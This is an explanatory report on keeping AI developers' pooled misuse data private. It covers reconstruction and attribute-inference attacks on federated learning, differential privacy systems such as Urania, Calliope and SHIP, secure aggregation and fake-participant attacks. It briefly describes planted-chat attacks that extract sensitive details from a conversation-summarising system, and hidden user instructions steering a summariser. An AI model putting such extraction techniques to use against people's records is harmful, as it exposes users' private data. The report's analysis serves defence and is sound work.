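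With larger models, an attacker has to search for the training data instead of calculating it by division. As Yue, Jin and colleagues describe in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), the attacker starts with random data, computes the update it would produce and adjusts the data until that update matches the real one. This tends to work best early in training. In *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) consider the coordinator the most dangerous attacker because it sees every participant's updates over time and controls the model that each one receives.

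Yue and colleagues showed that a participant could also attack, by sending manipulated updates to reconstruct other participants' images. Some standard defences instead improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%. A competitor in the pool would be in the same position as this participant.

### Small regressions, classifiers and language models

A regression with ten coefficients is too small to store thousands of records, so the main danger is that somebody uses it to infer a hidden attribute. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, consider an attacker who knows everything about each person in a dataset, including the outcome, except for one yes-or-no attribute. The attacker tries both values and keeps the one that makes the model's prediction more accurate. For linear regression, they prove that the share of correct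 guesses is at least

1 − 4*E*/*θ*²,

where *E* is the model's mean squared error on the data and *θ* is the coefficient of the hidden attribute. A guess can be wrong only if the model's error for that person is at least half of *θ*, and a model with a small *E* can't have many errors that large.

Suppose that asking about pathogens adds 30 points to an account's risk score. If the mean squared error is 45 (a typical error of about 7 points), the attacker guesses correctly for at least 80% of accounts. If the typical error is 15 points, the formula doesn't guarantee any correct guesses.

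The attack works best with a model fitted only to the target developer's records. Diana and colleagues show how an eavesdropper can rebuild such a model from enough of the messages a participant exchanges with the coordinator. In the linear regression described earlier, the coordinator doesn't need to collect many messages, because it can compute each developer's local coefficients from the sums that developer sends. In a meta-analysis, each developer sends the coefficients themselves.

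This matters less for a large developer than for a small one. A ten-coefficient model fitted to 15,000 accounts describes a general pattern that would hold about equally well for people who aren't in the data, but a 17-term model fitted to a few dozen cases has partly memorised them. Diana and colleagues also found that attacks on the updates themselves weaken quickly as the amount of data grows. In their regression experiment, such an attack predicted people's gender with 60% accuracy when a participant had 64 records, but did no better than chance with 256.

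A misuse classifier that reads text has far more parameters than a small regression, so results from small regressions are not reassuring here. In the same work, an attack on updates still reached 71% accuracy on a classification task at a size where it failed on regression. Much of the work on rebuilding whole records uses images, so it shows that reconstruction is possible but not how often it would succeed with chats.

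With text, model updates can also reveal which words the training data contained. The first layer of a classifier often has a separate row of numbers for each word or word fragment. If the developers train this layer, a batch of conversations normally changes only the rows for the words it contains, so a coordinator who sees which rows changed can list those words. For thousands of conversations the list would cover most of the language, but for a handful it could reveal what they were about. Larger batches and less frequent updates reduce this risk.

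A language model trained on the logs carries the most risk because it learns to produce text that resembles its training text. As Mehta notes, attackers have extracted word-for-word passages from such models, including personal details. To avoid this, developers might keep the model private and share only synthetic conversations that it writes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tests this approach by planting artificial examples in the training data, then training a second model on the synthetic conversations to detect traces of those examples that are fainter than copied text. Searching the conversations for real names would miss such leaks.

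### Outputs in order of risk

No experiment has compared all these outputs on the same records, so the order below is a judgement. It runs from the least risky to the most and assumes that each output covers a few thousand accounts. (A count of two people can be worse than a summary of 10,000.)

1. A few counts in categories fixed in advance. They contain no text and far fewer numbers than there are accounts, and the developers can check every cell before release.
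2. The coefficients of a small joint regression. These are also few, but a model that fits well can help someone infer a hidden attribute, and each developer has to send the coordinator more detailed sums along the way.
3. Thousands of topic counts. There may be enough of them for membership inference even if every count is large. The risk is higher if the topics come from the data, because a title can describe a small group.
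4. Free-text summaries. A sentence can contain any detail from any conversation, users can influence what the model writes, and the final check depends on another model's judgement.
5. Updates from training a misuse classifier. They contain millions of numbers computed directly from the logs, without a step that leaves out private details, and small batches may allow the coordinator to rebuild records. The finished classifier is safer to share, because it mixes everyone's records and returns only a score.
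6. The weights of a language model trained on logs. The model may have memorised whole passages, and everyone who receives a copy can search it for them indefinitely, with no query log and no way for the developers to take it back.

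## Differential privacy and the choice of what to protect

Thresholds, blocked functions and privacy checks each guard against particular attacks, and researchers keep finding others. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one unit's data can affect the released results, whatever an attacker knows and however they combine those results. The unit may be a conversation, an account, a person or a whole company. If it is the wrong one, even a strong guarantee can leave people exposed.

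### The definition

Let *M* be a method that turns a dataset into a released result, with some randomness along the way. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a unit the other lacks. *M* is differentially private, with a privacy loss of ε (epsilon), if for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*].

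The rule applies in both directions, so adding or removing one unit can make a result at most *e*ᵋ times more or less likely. If ε is 0, the data have no effect on the result, so it protects privacy perfectly but is useless. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

Epsilon also limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a colleague is in a dataset of banned accounts. A release can multiply the odds by at most *e*ᵋ, so with ε = 1 the chance can rise to no more than 1.1%. With ε = 5 it could reach 37%, and with ε = 17 it could pass 99.99%, so the bound offers almost no protection at that level. These are worst cases, and a real attack may reveal far less.

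Liu and colleagues use a common variant that adds a tiny probability, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. δ allows for rare failures, and systems that publish words found in the data need it. If only one conversation contains a certain word, the chance of publishing that word is zero once the conversation is removed. Multiplying zero by *e*ᵋ still gives zero, so without δ the system could never publish the word.

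### Noise in the three-developer example

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest change one unit can make to the count, divided by ε. About 95% of the time, the noise changes the count by less than three times this scale.

Suppose everyone has one account and ε is 1. Each person can change a count by one, so the noise is about ±3. The three developers had flagged 79 accounts with tool access and 92 without, which gave an odds ratio of 3.44. If the noise moved both counts by 3 in opposite directions, the odds ratio would be 3.2 or 3.7. That change is small compared with the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 2.5 to 4.6 before any noise was added.

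The same noise makes a count of two useless. The published figure would usually fall between −1 and 5, and would be negative about 7% of the time. Readers could not tell two accounts from none, which is the purpose of the noise. DataSHIELD's threshold rule also hides such a count, but its error message reveals that the cell contains 1 or 2. With noise, the server can answer every time, so there are no refusals that could reveal the count.

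If one person may hold ten accounts, hiding that person requires noise of about ±30. The count of 79 could then come out anywhere from 49 to 109, and the odds ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 7.0. Tool access would still appear to be associated with misuse, but the developers would have little idea how strongly.

Hiding a developer's entire contribution would make the total useless. Developer A accounts for 100 of the 171 flagged accounts, so the noise would have to be about ±300. More members would help, because the noise depends on the largest contribution and the total grows with each member. If all the developers were equally large, the noise would be half the total with six members and 5% of it with 60, but there are not 60 leading AI developers.

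### How losses add up

Privacy losses add up over queries. Two answers with ε = 1 each have a combined loss of at most 2, even if the analyst chose the second query after seeing the first answer. A data holder can therefore set a limit on the total loss, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when the queries reach it.

A privacy budget prevents an attacker from cancelling out the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If an attacker splits a budget of 1 across 100 repeats of the same count, each answer has a budget of 0.01 and 100 times the noise. Averaging the 100 answers reduces the error only tenfold, so the attacker ends up with ten times the error of asking once with the whole budget.

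Honest analysts pay the same price. The joint logistic regression took nine rounds, so each round would get a ninth of the budget, which the score vector and the information matrix would have to share. (Tighter methods of accounting exist for long series of queries, but the loss still grows.)

Liu and colleagues rely on two further rules that conserve the privacy budget. Queries about separate groups of records together use only as much of the budget as the query that uses the most. Each account is in one cell of the table of flags by tool access, so the whole table uses no more than a single count. Calculations based only on released results use none. The developers could therefore publish a noisy table once and work out the odds ratio from it, instead of running nine rounds.

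### Facts about groups

Differential privacy hides whether any one unit is in the data, but not what the data show about a group as a whole. Suppose 3,900 of the 4,000 accounts from one university are flagged for questions about pathogens. Adding noise of ±3 to the count would leave that pattern obvious, and readers might suspect everyone who works there, including people with no account. The release would still satisfy differential privacy because it would look almost the same if any one account were removed.

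For the small laboratory with four flagged accounts, however, noise of ±3 would hide that all four are flagged, because each account makes up a large part of the result.

A true finding can also harm a group. If a noisy table showed that developers ban accounts from one country at three times the usual rate, honest users there might face more suspicion or lose access. The risk-score model in which questions about pathogens add 30 points raises a similar problem. Anyone who knows the model can use it to guess a hidden attribute, even for people whose records were not used to fit it. The developers would have to decide separately whether to publish such results.

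### Conversation, account, person, organisation, developer

The table below compares units of privacy for the count of 171 flagged accounts, with ε = 1. The limits on how much one unit can add to the count are assumptions, except for A's 100 accounts.

| Unit | Most it can add to the count | 95% noise | What can still stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 | ±3 | A person with many conversations |
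| Account | 1 | ±3 | A person with several accounts |
| Person | 10 | ±30 | A workplace with many flagged staff |
| Customer organisation | 30 | ±90 | The developer's own figures |
| Developer | 100 | ±300 | Very little, but the total is lost too |

A differential privacy guarantee for a single unit of data, such as a conversation, weakens in proportion to the number of units a person contributes. If a system protects each conversation with ε = 1, a person with ten conversations is protected only with ε = 10. Including or removing all ten could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000.

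*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's image tools, shows how much the unit of protection matters. The researchers analysed 2.1 million conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, without anyone reading a prompt or looking at an image. The total privacy budget for all their statistics was at most 0.04, which is very strict. They describe their aim as protecting individual users, but the formal guarantee covers a single conversation. The limit on privacy loss therefore rises to 1 for someone with 25 conversations, which is still good protection, and to 10 for someone with 250.

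In a misuse pool, the people with the most conversations are often the ones an attacker would most want to find. A company could truthfully call its statistics differentially private while offering little protection to a security researcher who tests its models every day.

Protecting a person requires limiting how much each person can contribute. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each user's contributions and scales them down if the total exceeds a fixed cap. The noise then depends on the cap, not on how many records the user has. But the cap also changes what the statistics measure. With a cap of ten, an offender with 40 accounts adds only ten to the count, which is reasonable for estimating how many people misuse a system but not for estimating how much misuse there is.

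The developer also has to know which accounts belong to the same person, and offenders try to hide this. If it hasn't linked the 40 accounts, it treats them as 40 people. Even if A and B each linked their own accounts perfectly, they would miss that someone uses both. If each applied a cap of ten, that person could contribute 20 accounts to the pool, and the privacy loss would double.

### Small datasets and populations of millions

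Huth and colleagues tested whether a privacy budget would stop their covariance attack, using the same synthetic health dataset of 9,379 records on three servers. They tried budgets from ln 1.01 to ln 3, or about 0.01 to 1.1. None allowed enough runs of the attack to average out the noise. For a given budget, adding more noise to each answer generally made the attack more accurate, because each run used less of the budget, but never accurate enough to recover the true values.

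The same budgets also prevented ordinary analysis. A single covariance used up the whole budget even with the most noise Huth and colleagues tried, so an analyst could not get the means, variances and covariance of just two variables. They concluded that differential privacy was impractical for platforms such as DataSHIELD, whose users want standard tools like linear models.

That conclusion does not carry over directly to millions of accounts, because one record matters less in a larger dataset. If two scores each run from 0 to 100, one account can change their covariance by at most about 10,000/*n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. At ε = 1, the noise would be roughly ±10 with about 3,100 accounts, the average per server in the test, and ±0.003 with 10 million. For the same amount of noise, the covariance of the larger dataset would use about 1/3,200 as much of the privacy budget. Huth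 and colleagues cut off their measurements at ln 3, so their results do not show how far a covariance exceeded the budget, or how many records would have been enough.

A larger dataset does not help the attacker in the same way. The attacker has to multiply a covariance by roughly *n* to turn it into an equation in the hidden scores, and this multiplies the noise too. The noise in the equation is about as large as the most one account could contribute, however many accounts there are. An attacker who wants 400 equations has to divide the privacy budget among them, which makes the noise in each another 400 times larger.

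The Gemini study confirms that strict budgets can work at scale, at least for counts and percentages. Its roughly 800 clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations each. A count that used the whole budget of 0.04 would ordinarily have noise of ±75, or 3% of an average cluster. The study needed many counts, but random sampling reduced the privacy loss from each one, because an attacker cannot be sure that a given conversation is in the sample. If each conversation had a 1% chance of inclusion, for example, analysts could use a budget of about 1.6 on the sample while keeping the overall loss at 0.04.

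Tucker-Ray and colleagues still treat their results as directional. Some of their country rankings depend on differences of 0.1 percentage points. They also could not check the model's classifications by reading conversations, so noise isn't the only source of error.

Misuse data can be closer to Huth and colleagues' dataset than to Gemini's. Flagged accounts may number only in the hundreds, and developers would want to include every case, so they could not gain much from sampling. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, the 54 that used Claude for lateral movement had risk scores about 10 points above the average. With ε = 1, the noise in the average of 54 scores would be about ±5.6 points, more than half the difference. If six developers had 54 such accounts each and added noise once to the combined average, the noise would be only ±0.9 points. Pooling would therefore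 reduce the noise needed to protect privacy, as well as making the estimate more precise.

A full table of techniques would be harder to protect. The average account in that study used about 17 of the 482 techniques, so removing it would change about 17 counts. With a cap of 17 techniques per account and ε = 1, every count would have noise of about ±51. That much noise would make the count of 54 cases of lateral movement unreliable, and techniques with fewer than 12 cases would be indistinguishable from noise. The developers would do better to agree in advance on a few techniques to count.

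### Urania

Developers also want to find kinds of misuse that they have not thought to count. Anthropic's Clio does this with written descriptions of clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply differential privacy to such rich text. Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, gets around the difficulty by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions:

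1. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private clustering method finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common words.
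5. Another model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

Instructions that a user hides in a chat can only influence which five keywords the model picks. The list of about 200 keywords also has to be safe, so Liu and colleagues build it either from public conversations or with differential privacy. The total privacy budget is the sum of the amounts used for the clustering, the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and, if it is built with differential privacy, the keyword list.

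Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chats. The privacy budgets below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Urania found 91% of the topics when it used no noise, so most of the loss came from the privacy protection. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the largest privacy budget to 300 at the smallest. The paper calls ε = 5 "high privacy", but it is 125 times the budget of the Gemini study.

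A language model comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. That is weak evidence of quality, because in separate scoring both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio copy put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A misuse analyst could easily miss a new scam under such a vague title.

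Each run of the leakage test used 100 synthetic conversations, and half of the 200 runs included one sensitive conversation about health. An attacker guessed whether it was there from how closely the published summaries resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania with ε = 21. With 200 runs, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, and the test mainly shows that this attack was weak.

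The planted-chat attack is a better test. When Annamalai and colleagues used it on Clio, every disease they extracted with confidence was correct. On Urania with ε = 25, only 15–51% were correct, depending on the language model, because the noise could put an unrelated disease in the description. With ε = 50, all were correct for one model.

### Newer systems

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clustering step, which caused much of Urania's trouble. The system, also from Google, collects keywords from all the conversations, adds noise to the counts and publishes only the common ones. A language model proposes topics from those keywords and sorts the conversations into them, and the process repeats within each topic. When the privacy budget is small, Calliope publishes fewer keywords and its topics become broader, whereas Urania's clusters become close to random.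 Calliope did better than Urania at budgets of 0.1 to 10 when judges matched conversations to descriptions, but it cost about $175 to run on the largest dataset, compared with $40 for Urania.

With no privacy budget, Calliope's topics come entirely from the language model's training. The topics may still look sensible, so a reader might not notice that a new kind of misuse is missing.

A new category generally has to appear in many conversations before the rule for publishing new keywords would reveal it. If each conversation supplies up to five keywords, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper requires a keyword's noisy count to exceed 66. If the developers split the same budget equally among ten such searches, each count has to exceed 657. A scam that had appeared in 20 conversations would almost certainly stay hidden either way.

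*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, for analysts who know their questions in advance. It identifies the attributes those questions involve and classifies every conversation by them. It then releases a synthetic table of artificial rows with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. Where privacy thresholds remove rare categories, a language model suggests replacements from general knowledge. On questions about WildChat, the public set of chats, answers based on SHIP's output were right 63% of the time with ε = 1, against 6% for Urania's.

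The comparison favours SHIP, since Urania was not designed to answer detailed statistical questions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that SHIP may benefit from arranging its categories in three levels, as their reference annotations do. Raising ε to 10 did not improve SHIP's accuracy, which was 59%, and this suggests that most of its remaining errors came from classification rather than noise. For a misuse pool with agreed questions, a better classifier might therefore improve accuracy more than a looser privacy budget would.

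### Who adds the noise

If the coordinator adds the noise, each developer sends exact figures and noise is added only once to the published total, about ±3 in the example. Razeghi's system works this way, and its trusted party also sees the raw records. The drawback for rival companies is that the coordinator learns each one's exact figures.

If each developer adds noise before sending its count, nobody else sees an exact figure. This would suit DataSHIELD, where the analyst can see each site's results. But the total then includes noise from all three developers, which partly cancels out and leaves an error of about ±5. The error grows with the square root of the number of developers, so with 20 it would be around ±12. The noise doesn't hide the companies' own figures, because A's size is still clear when noise of ±3 is added to its 100,000 accounts.

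The developers can also produce the noise jointly. Each adds a smaller random amount to its own figures, chosen so that the combined noise is no more than a single coordinator would add. They then combine their figures with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum. The total is as accurate as if a coordinator had added the noise, but no coordinator has to see each developer's figures.

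The joint method depends on the developers' honesty, because each knows the noise it added. If A and B worked together, they could subtract their own counts and noise from the total. Only C's share of the noise would then protect C's users. The developers could guard against this by each adding more than their share of noise, but the total would be less accurate.

### Several pools, one set of logs

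A person's privacy losses add up across all the releases that use their data, no matter who receives the results. Suppose A contributes to a misuse pool, joins a separate incident exchange and publishes its own study of how people use its chatbot, with ε = 1 for each. An account that appears in all three has a total loss of up to 3, although each project can correctly report a loss of 1.

The coordinator of one pool cannot see what A releases elsewhere, so A has to keep the ledger. Every release based on the logs would need to pass through one system that records its ε and blocks further releases once the privacy budget is used up. The ledger can't account for exact figures, because they have no finite ε. If A also publishes exact counts of banned accounts, the guarantee covers only its noisy releases. Nobody can keep a complete ledger for a person who uses several companies' products unless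 the companies can link that person's accounts.

A can give both pools the same noisy table, which uses no more of its privacy budget than giving it to one. It could also divide its accounts at random between the pools. Each pool could then use the full budget, but on only half the data, and for rare misuse the loss of data would outweigh the benefit of the larger budget.

The members of a pool have to agree on who may use the privacy budget. If six companies each get a sixth of it for their own questions, noise of ±3 becomes ±18. Without such a division, one company could use up the budget on questions that matter only to it.

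Privacy loss also accumulates over time. If a developer allows a fresh ε of 1 every quarter, an account active for three years has a total loss of up to 12, and *e*¹² is about 160,000. Cohen and colleagues, who developed Calliope, describe how to make regular updates without exhausting the budget as an open problem. Until someone solves it, developers that expect new kinds of misuse will have to reserve part of each year's budget for future questions.

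## Protecting each company's own figures

Noise large enough to hide one developer's entire contribution would also obscure the pooled total, so developers need other ways to keep their figures from one another.

Avraam and colleagues mention commercial value as one reason to use DataSHIELD, because an organisation can let others analyse its data without giving up control of a commercial asset. But DataSHIELD can, by design, show each site's results separately, and its thresholds don't hide large totals. An analyst could therefore see that company A has flagged 100 of its 100,000 accounts, even if A treats both numbers as trade secrets.

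### What a developer's counts can reveal

A rival who saw these counts every quarter could learn about several parts of the business:

- User numbers and growth. A flag rate requires a total number of accounts, and two quarters' totals show how fast the service is growing.
- Customer mix. A breakdown by country, industry or tool access shows who uses the product.
- Misuse rate. B flags 0.14% of its accounts and A flags 0.10%, a difference that A's sales team could mention to B's customers.
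- Detector strength. If A's flags double in the month it launches a new classifier, the old one was probably missing a lot.
- Gaps in safeguards. If every developer but one finds accounts running a certain scam, the exception may be unable to detect it.

Gaps in safeguards are the most dangerous to publish, because offenders could use them to choose a company. The other figures are easy to misread. B's higher rate could come from more misuse among its users, from better detection, or from chance, since a count of 21 has a standard error of about 4.6.

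### Finding a rival's count by subtraction

When only A and B pool their data, the total is 121 flagged accounts. A can subtract its own 100 to find that B contributed 21, and B can work out A's figure the same way.

Adding C brings the total to 171. B can now tell only that A and C have 150 between them. But if B and C share their figures, they can subtract 21 and 50 from the total and get A's 100. In a pool of any size, all the members but one can work out the remaining member's figure this way.

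A public statement can have the same effect as collusion. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans. If A published its count of 100 flags, B could subtract that and its own 21 from the total to get C's 50. This would expose C's count even though C had published nothing, so members need to agree on what each may publish separately.

Changes in membership can also reveal a company's count. Suppose D joins and the pool recomputes last quarter's total to include it. If the total rises from 171 to 231, D had 60 flagged accounts. Recomputing an old total without a member that has left reveals that member's count in the same way. The pool can avoid this by leaving old totals unchanged and including D only from the next quarter. Members could still estimate D's count if the total had been stable before D joined, but admitting several companies at once would make this harder.

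Publishing a second statistic can undo the protection of the first. Suppose the three developers release a precise standard deviation of their counts along with the total, to show how much they differ. Anyone can then work out the sum of the squared counts, which is 100² + 21² + 50² = 12,941. C subtracts its own contributions and learns that the other two counts add up to 121 and their squares add up to 10,441. Only 100 and 21 fit, and C can guess from the companies' sizes which is which.

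### Rules from business statistics

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish the total sales of an industry with one very large firm. They commonly use two kinds of rules to decide which totals to withhold.

A dominance rule withholds a total if its few largest contributors make up too much of it. For example, an office might set the limit at 85% for the two largest. A and C together have 150 of the 171 flagged accounts, or 88%, so the pool could not publish the total under this rule.

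The p-percent rule is based on how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. The second-largest contributor can usually make the best estimate of the largest, because it can subtract the most from the total. If *T* is the total, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest, the rule withholds the total when

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

In the example, C subtracts its own 50 from 171 and knows that A has at most 121 flagged accounts. That estimate is 21% too high, because it includes B's 21 accounts. The pool could therefore publish the total if *p* were 10 or 20, but not if it were 25.

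The same calculation gives a different answer for the number of accounts. C can subtract its own 50,000 accounts from the total of 165,000 to get 115,000, which is within 15% of A's 100,000. With *p* = 20, the pool could publish the number of flagged accounts but not the total number of accounts. It could still publish the flag rate alone, which would leave C with one equation and several unknowns. That would help only as long as C couldn't find the other companies' user numbers elsewhere.

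The basic p-percent rule assumes that C knows only that B's count cannot be negative. If C has reason to think that B flagged between 15 and 25 accounts, it can estimate that A flagged between 96 and 106. Stricter versions of the rule allow for such knowledge. But none of these rules, applied to single companies, protects A if B and C work together.

The rules are also needed when a minimum number of companies is required, because a total from ten developers reveals a lot about one of them if that developer has 95% of the flagged accounts.

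### Adding numbers that nobody else sees

Somebody has to see every company's figures to apply these rules, and in the simplest arrangement that is the coordinator. Secure aggregation removes this exposure by revealing only the sum.

In one common version, each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total. All the arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Suppose the masks are 417 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 803 for B and C.

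| Developer | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 + 417 + 250 | 767 |
| B | 21 − 417 + 803 | 407 |
| C | 50 − 250 − 803 = −1,003, plus 2,000 | 997 |

The three numbers add up to 2,171, and the remainder is 171.

The coordinator can't tell from these messages how many of the 171 flags came from each company. Suppose A had only 50 flags, C had 100 and their shared mask was 300. A would still have sent 50 + 417 + 300 = 767, and C would still have sent 997. Any other division of the 171 could also have produced the same messages with a different set of masks, and because the masks are random, all these sets are equally likely.

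The developers need new masks for every query. If A reused its masks next quarter and sent 779, the coordinator would know that A's count had risen by 12. The modulus must also be larger than any possible total, since a total of 1,171 would appear as 171. Real systems use much larger numbers.

Masking works for any statistic that consists of sums. In the joint logistic regression, the coordinator could work out A's whole row of the table from A's first message, but if every entry were masked, it could work out only the combined row for all three developers. A meta-analysis can use masks too, because its weighted average is one sum divided by another. Each developer would send its weight and its weight multiplied by its slope, both masked, so only C would see its odds ratio of 6.02.

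### What the masks do not protect

The total is still public, so a member can learn as much by subtraction as before. Colluding with the coordinator tells it nothing more. If B gives the coordinator its two masks, the mask between A and C still hides their separate counts. B and the coordinator learn only that A and C have 150 flags combined, which B could have worked out alone from the published total.

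If a developer drops out midway, the masks no longer cancel. Without C's message, the other two messages add up to 174, although A and B have 121 flags between them. A and B can fix the total by revealing the masks they share with C. But if C's message arrives late, the coordinator can remove both masks from it and read C's count. The coordinator can also get C's count by subtracting a total that excludes C from one that includes C.

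Systems for phones need elaborate protection against participants dropping out mid-round because phones often lose their connection. A handful of companies with reliable servers could instead cancel the round and start again with new masks.

False figures are harder to deal with. If C enters 5 instead of 50, the total is 126 and nobody can tell where the error is. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which proposes a related way for organisations to add up figures such as network traffic and security incidents, allows for participants who collude but assumes that nobody enters incorrect data. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden number lies within a permitted range. This would catch some typing errors, but not this one, because 5 is as plausible as 50. A company with a reason to understate its misuse figures could therefore do so with little risk of detection.

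### Fake participants

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, attacked a system that combined secure aggregation with jointly produced noise, to which each participant adds only a share. The attacker is the server that coordinates the training of a shared model:

1. The server adds fake participants, which it controls, to the system.
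2. It selects one real participant for a round and fills the other places with fakes.
3. It sends out a version of the model with altered weights, which make individual records easier to extract from an update.
4. The fakes send zeros and add no noise, so the "sum" is the real participant's update.

The cryptography works as intended, but the sum contains only one real contribution and very little noise. In a round of 100 participants, one participant's noise is typically about a tenth as large as the combined noise would have been.

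In a test with 50 participants who each held 20 images, the server could separate out most of the target's images (the paper gives both 87% and 95%) when the other 49 participants were fakes. The share fell to 40% when ten participants were real and to zero when 40 were. Noise made many of the images hard to recognise, though the server could sharpen some by averaging several copies. The attack also recovered text from film reviews.

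Such an attack is realistic in a system with millions of phones. Boenisch and colleagues note that Google researchers added 189 fake devices to the live training system for the company's phone keyboard. The attack would be harder in a pool of AI developers, where everyone knows who the members are. But a coordinator that passes all the messages could tell A that B and C were taking part, then impersonate both.

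Some of the defences that Boenisch and colleagues consider suit a small pool better than a phone network. One is for participants to check one another's identity. Phones have no direct way to do this, and a central register of cryptographic keys would still depend on an honest server. Six companies could exchange keys directly, sign a list of participants for each query and refuse to answer if too few had signed. Checking that every participant computed its update correctly would not help, because the participants the server controls could send correct updates, which the server could then subtract from the total.

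Each participant could instead add enough noise to protect itself without relying on the others, but this makes the result much less accurate. A better option would be a protocol that adds all the noise to the sum before anyone sees it. Boenisch and colleagues knew of no practical protocol for this and expected one to require a lot of computation because model updates contain so many numbers. A pool that publishes 20 counts would require far less.

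### Whom the developers have to trust

Secure aggregation is a form of multiparty computation. As *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) explains, multiparty computation lets several parties compute a function of their private data while revealing only what can be inferred from the result. The main alternatives are to give the figures to a trusted third party or to process them on secure hardware.

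| Method | Who can see a company's figures | Whom the companies have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party | Its staff and its security |
| Secure aggregation with pairwise masks | Nobody else, unless all the other members collude | At least one other member, and the software |
| Multiparty computation on two servers | Nobody else, unless the two operators collude | At least one operator, and the software |
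| Secure hardware | Nobody else, unless the hardware or program fails | The chip maker and whoever wrote and checked the program |

A trusted third party is the simplest option to set up and the most useful to analysts. It can spot a typing error, apply the p-percent rule and run any model the members agree on. But it holds every member's figures in one place. The team behind a cyber-risk platform at MIT told Help Net Security (*Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*) that companies often refused such arrangements because the third party could suffer a breach or release data by accident. The Frontier Model Forum may be a natural candidate because it has already built legal and technical arrangements to protect its members' intellectual property, but its staff would then know every member's misuse figures.

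Multiparty computation can compare numbers as well as add them. With secure aggregation, nobody knows which contribution is largest, so nobody can apply the p-percent rule. With multiparty computation, the developers could apply the rule as part of the computation and release the total only if it passes, although a refusal would still suggest that one company dominates the category. More complex computations take longer and are harder to explain to the lawyers who have to approve them.

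Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and prevents even the machine's owner from reading the program's memory. It can also produce signed evidence of which program it is running, which each developer can check before sending any figures. The hardware could fit almost any statistical model. But Boenisch and colleagues point out that it is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes. Choosing where to put the machine is also awkward. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, were all in the first phase of the Forum's exchange, and their rivals might not want one of them to have physical control of it.

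### Wages in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to measure the gender pay gap using payroll records. It spent more than a year looking for a way to keep each employer's data confidential. At first, no third party would risk receiving the raw salaries, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*.

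The solution was a form of multiparty computation run by Boston University. According to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university's server and the random numbers to a separate organisation, which adds up the random numbers from all the companies. The university then subtracts that sum from the sum of the disguised totals.

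Employers need only a web browser and can go offline once they have submitted their data, so dropouts are not a problem. However, the design needs a stronger assumption about trust, because the two organisations could collude to read every employer's totals without help from any employer. Lapets and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when both organisations want the project to succeed.

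The 2016 report covered more than 112,000 employees and found a gap of 23 cents per dollar, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. In 2017, 114 companies supplied data on 166,705 employees, about 16% of the area's workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The results suggested a larger gap than official estimates, which rely on what people tell interviewers about their pay.

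The project has continued for about a decade. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations supplied 125,000 records in 2025, and that the gender wage gap was 12 cents, down from 21 cents two years earlier. Massachusetts has also chosen the university's technology for a statewide programme that requires employers with at least 100 staff to report.

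The council also protects companies by limiting what it publishes. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives separate figures for an industry only if at least eight companies belong to it, which ruled out education, biotechnology and construction, among others. By 2025 the minimum was five, according to *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it's complicated* (2025). The six developers in the Forum's first phase could publish nothing under a minimum of eight, and under a minimum of five they could publish a total for a kind of misuse only if at least five of them had data on it.

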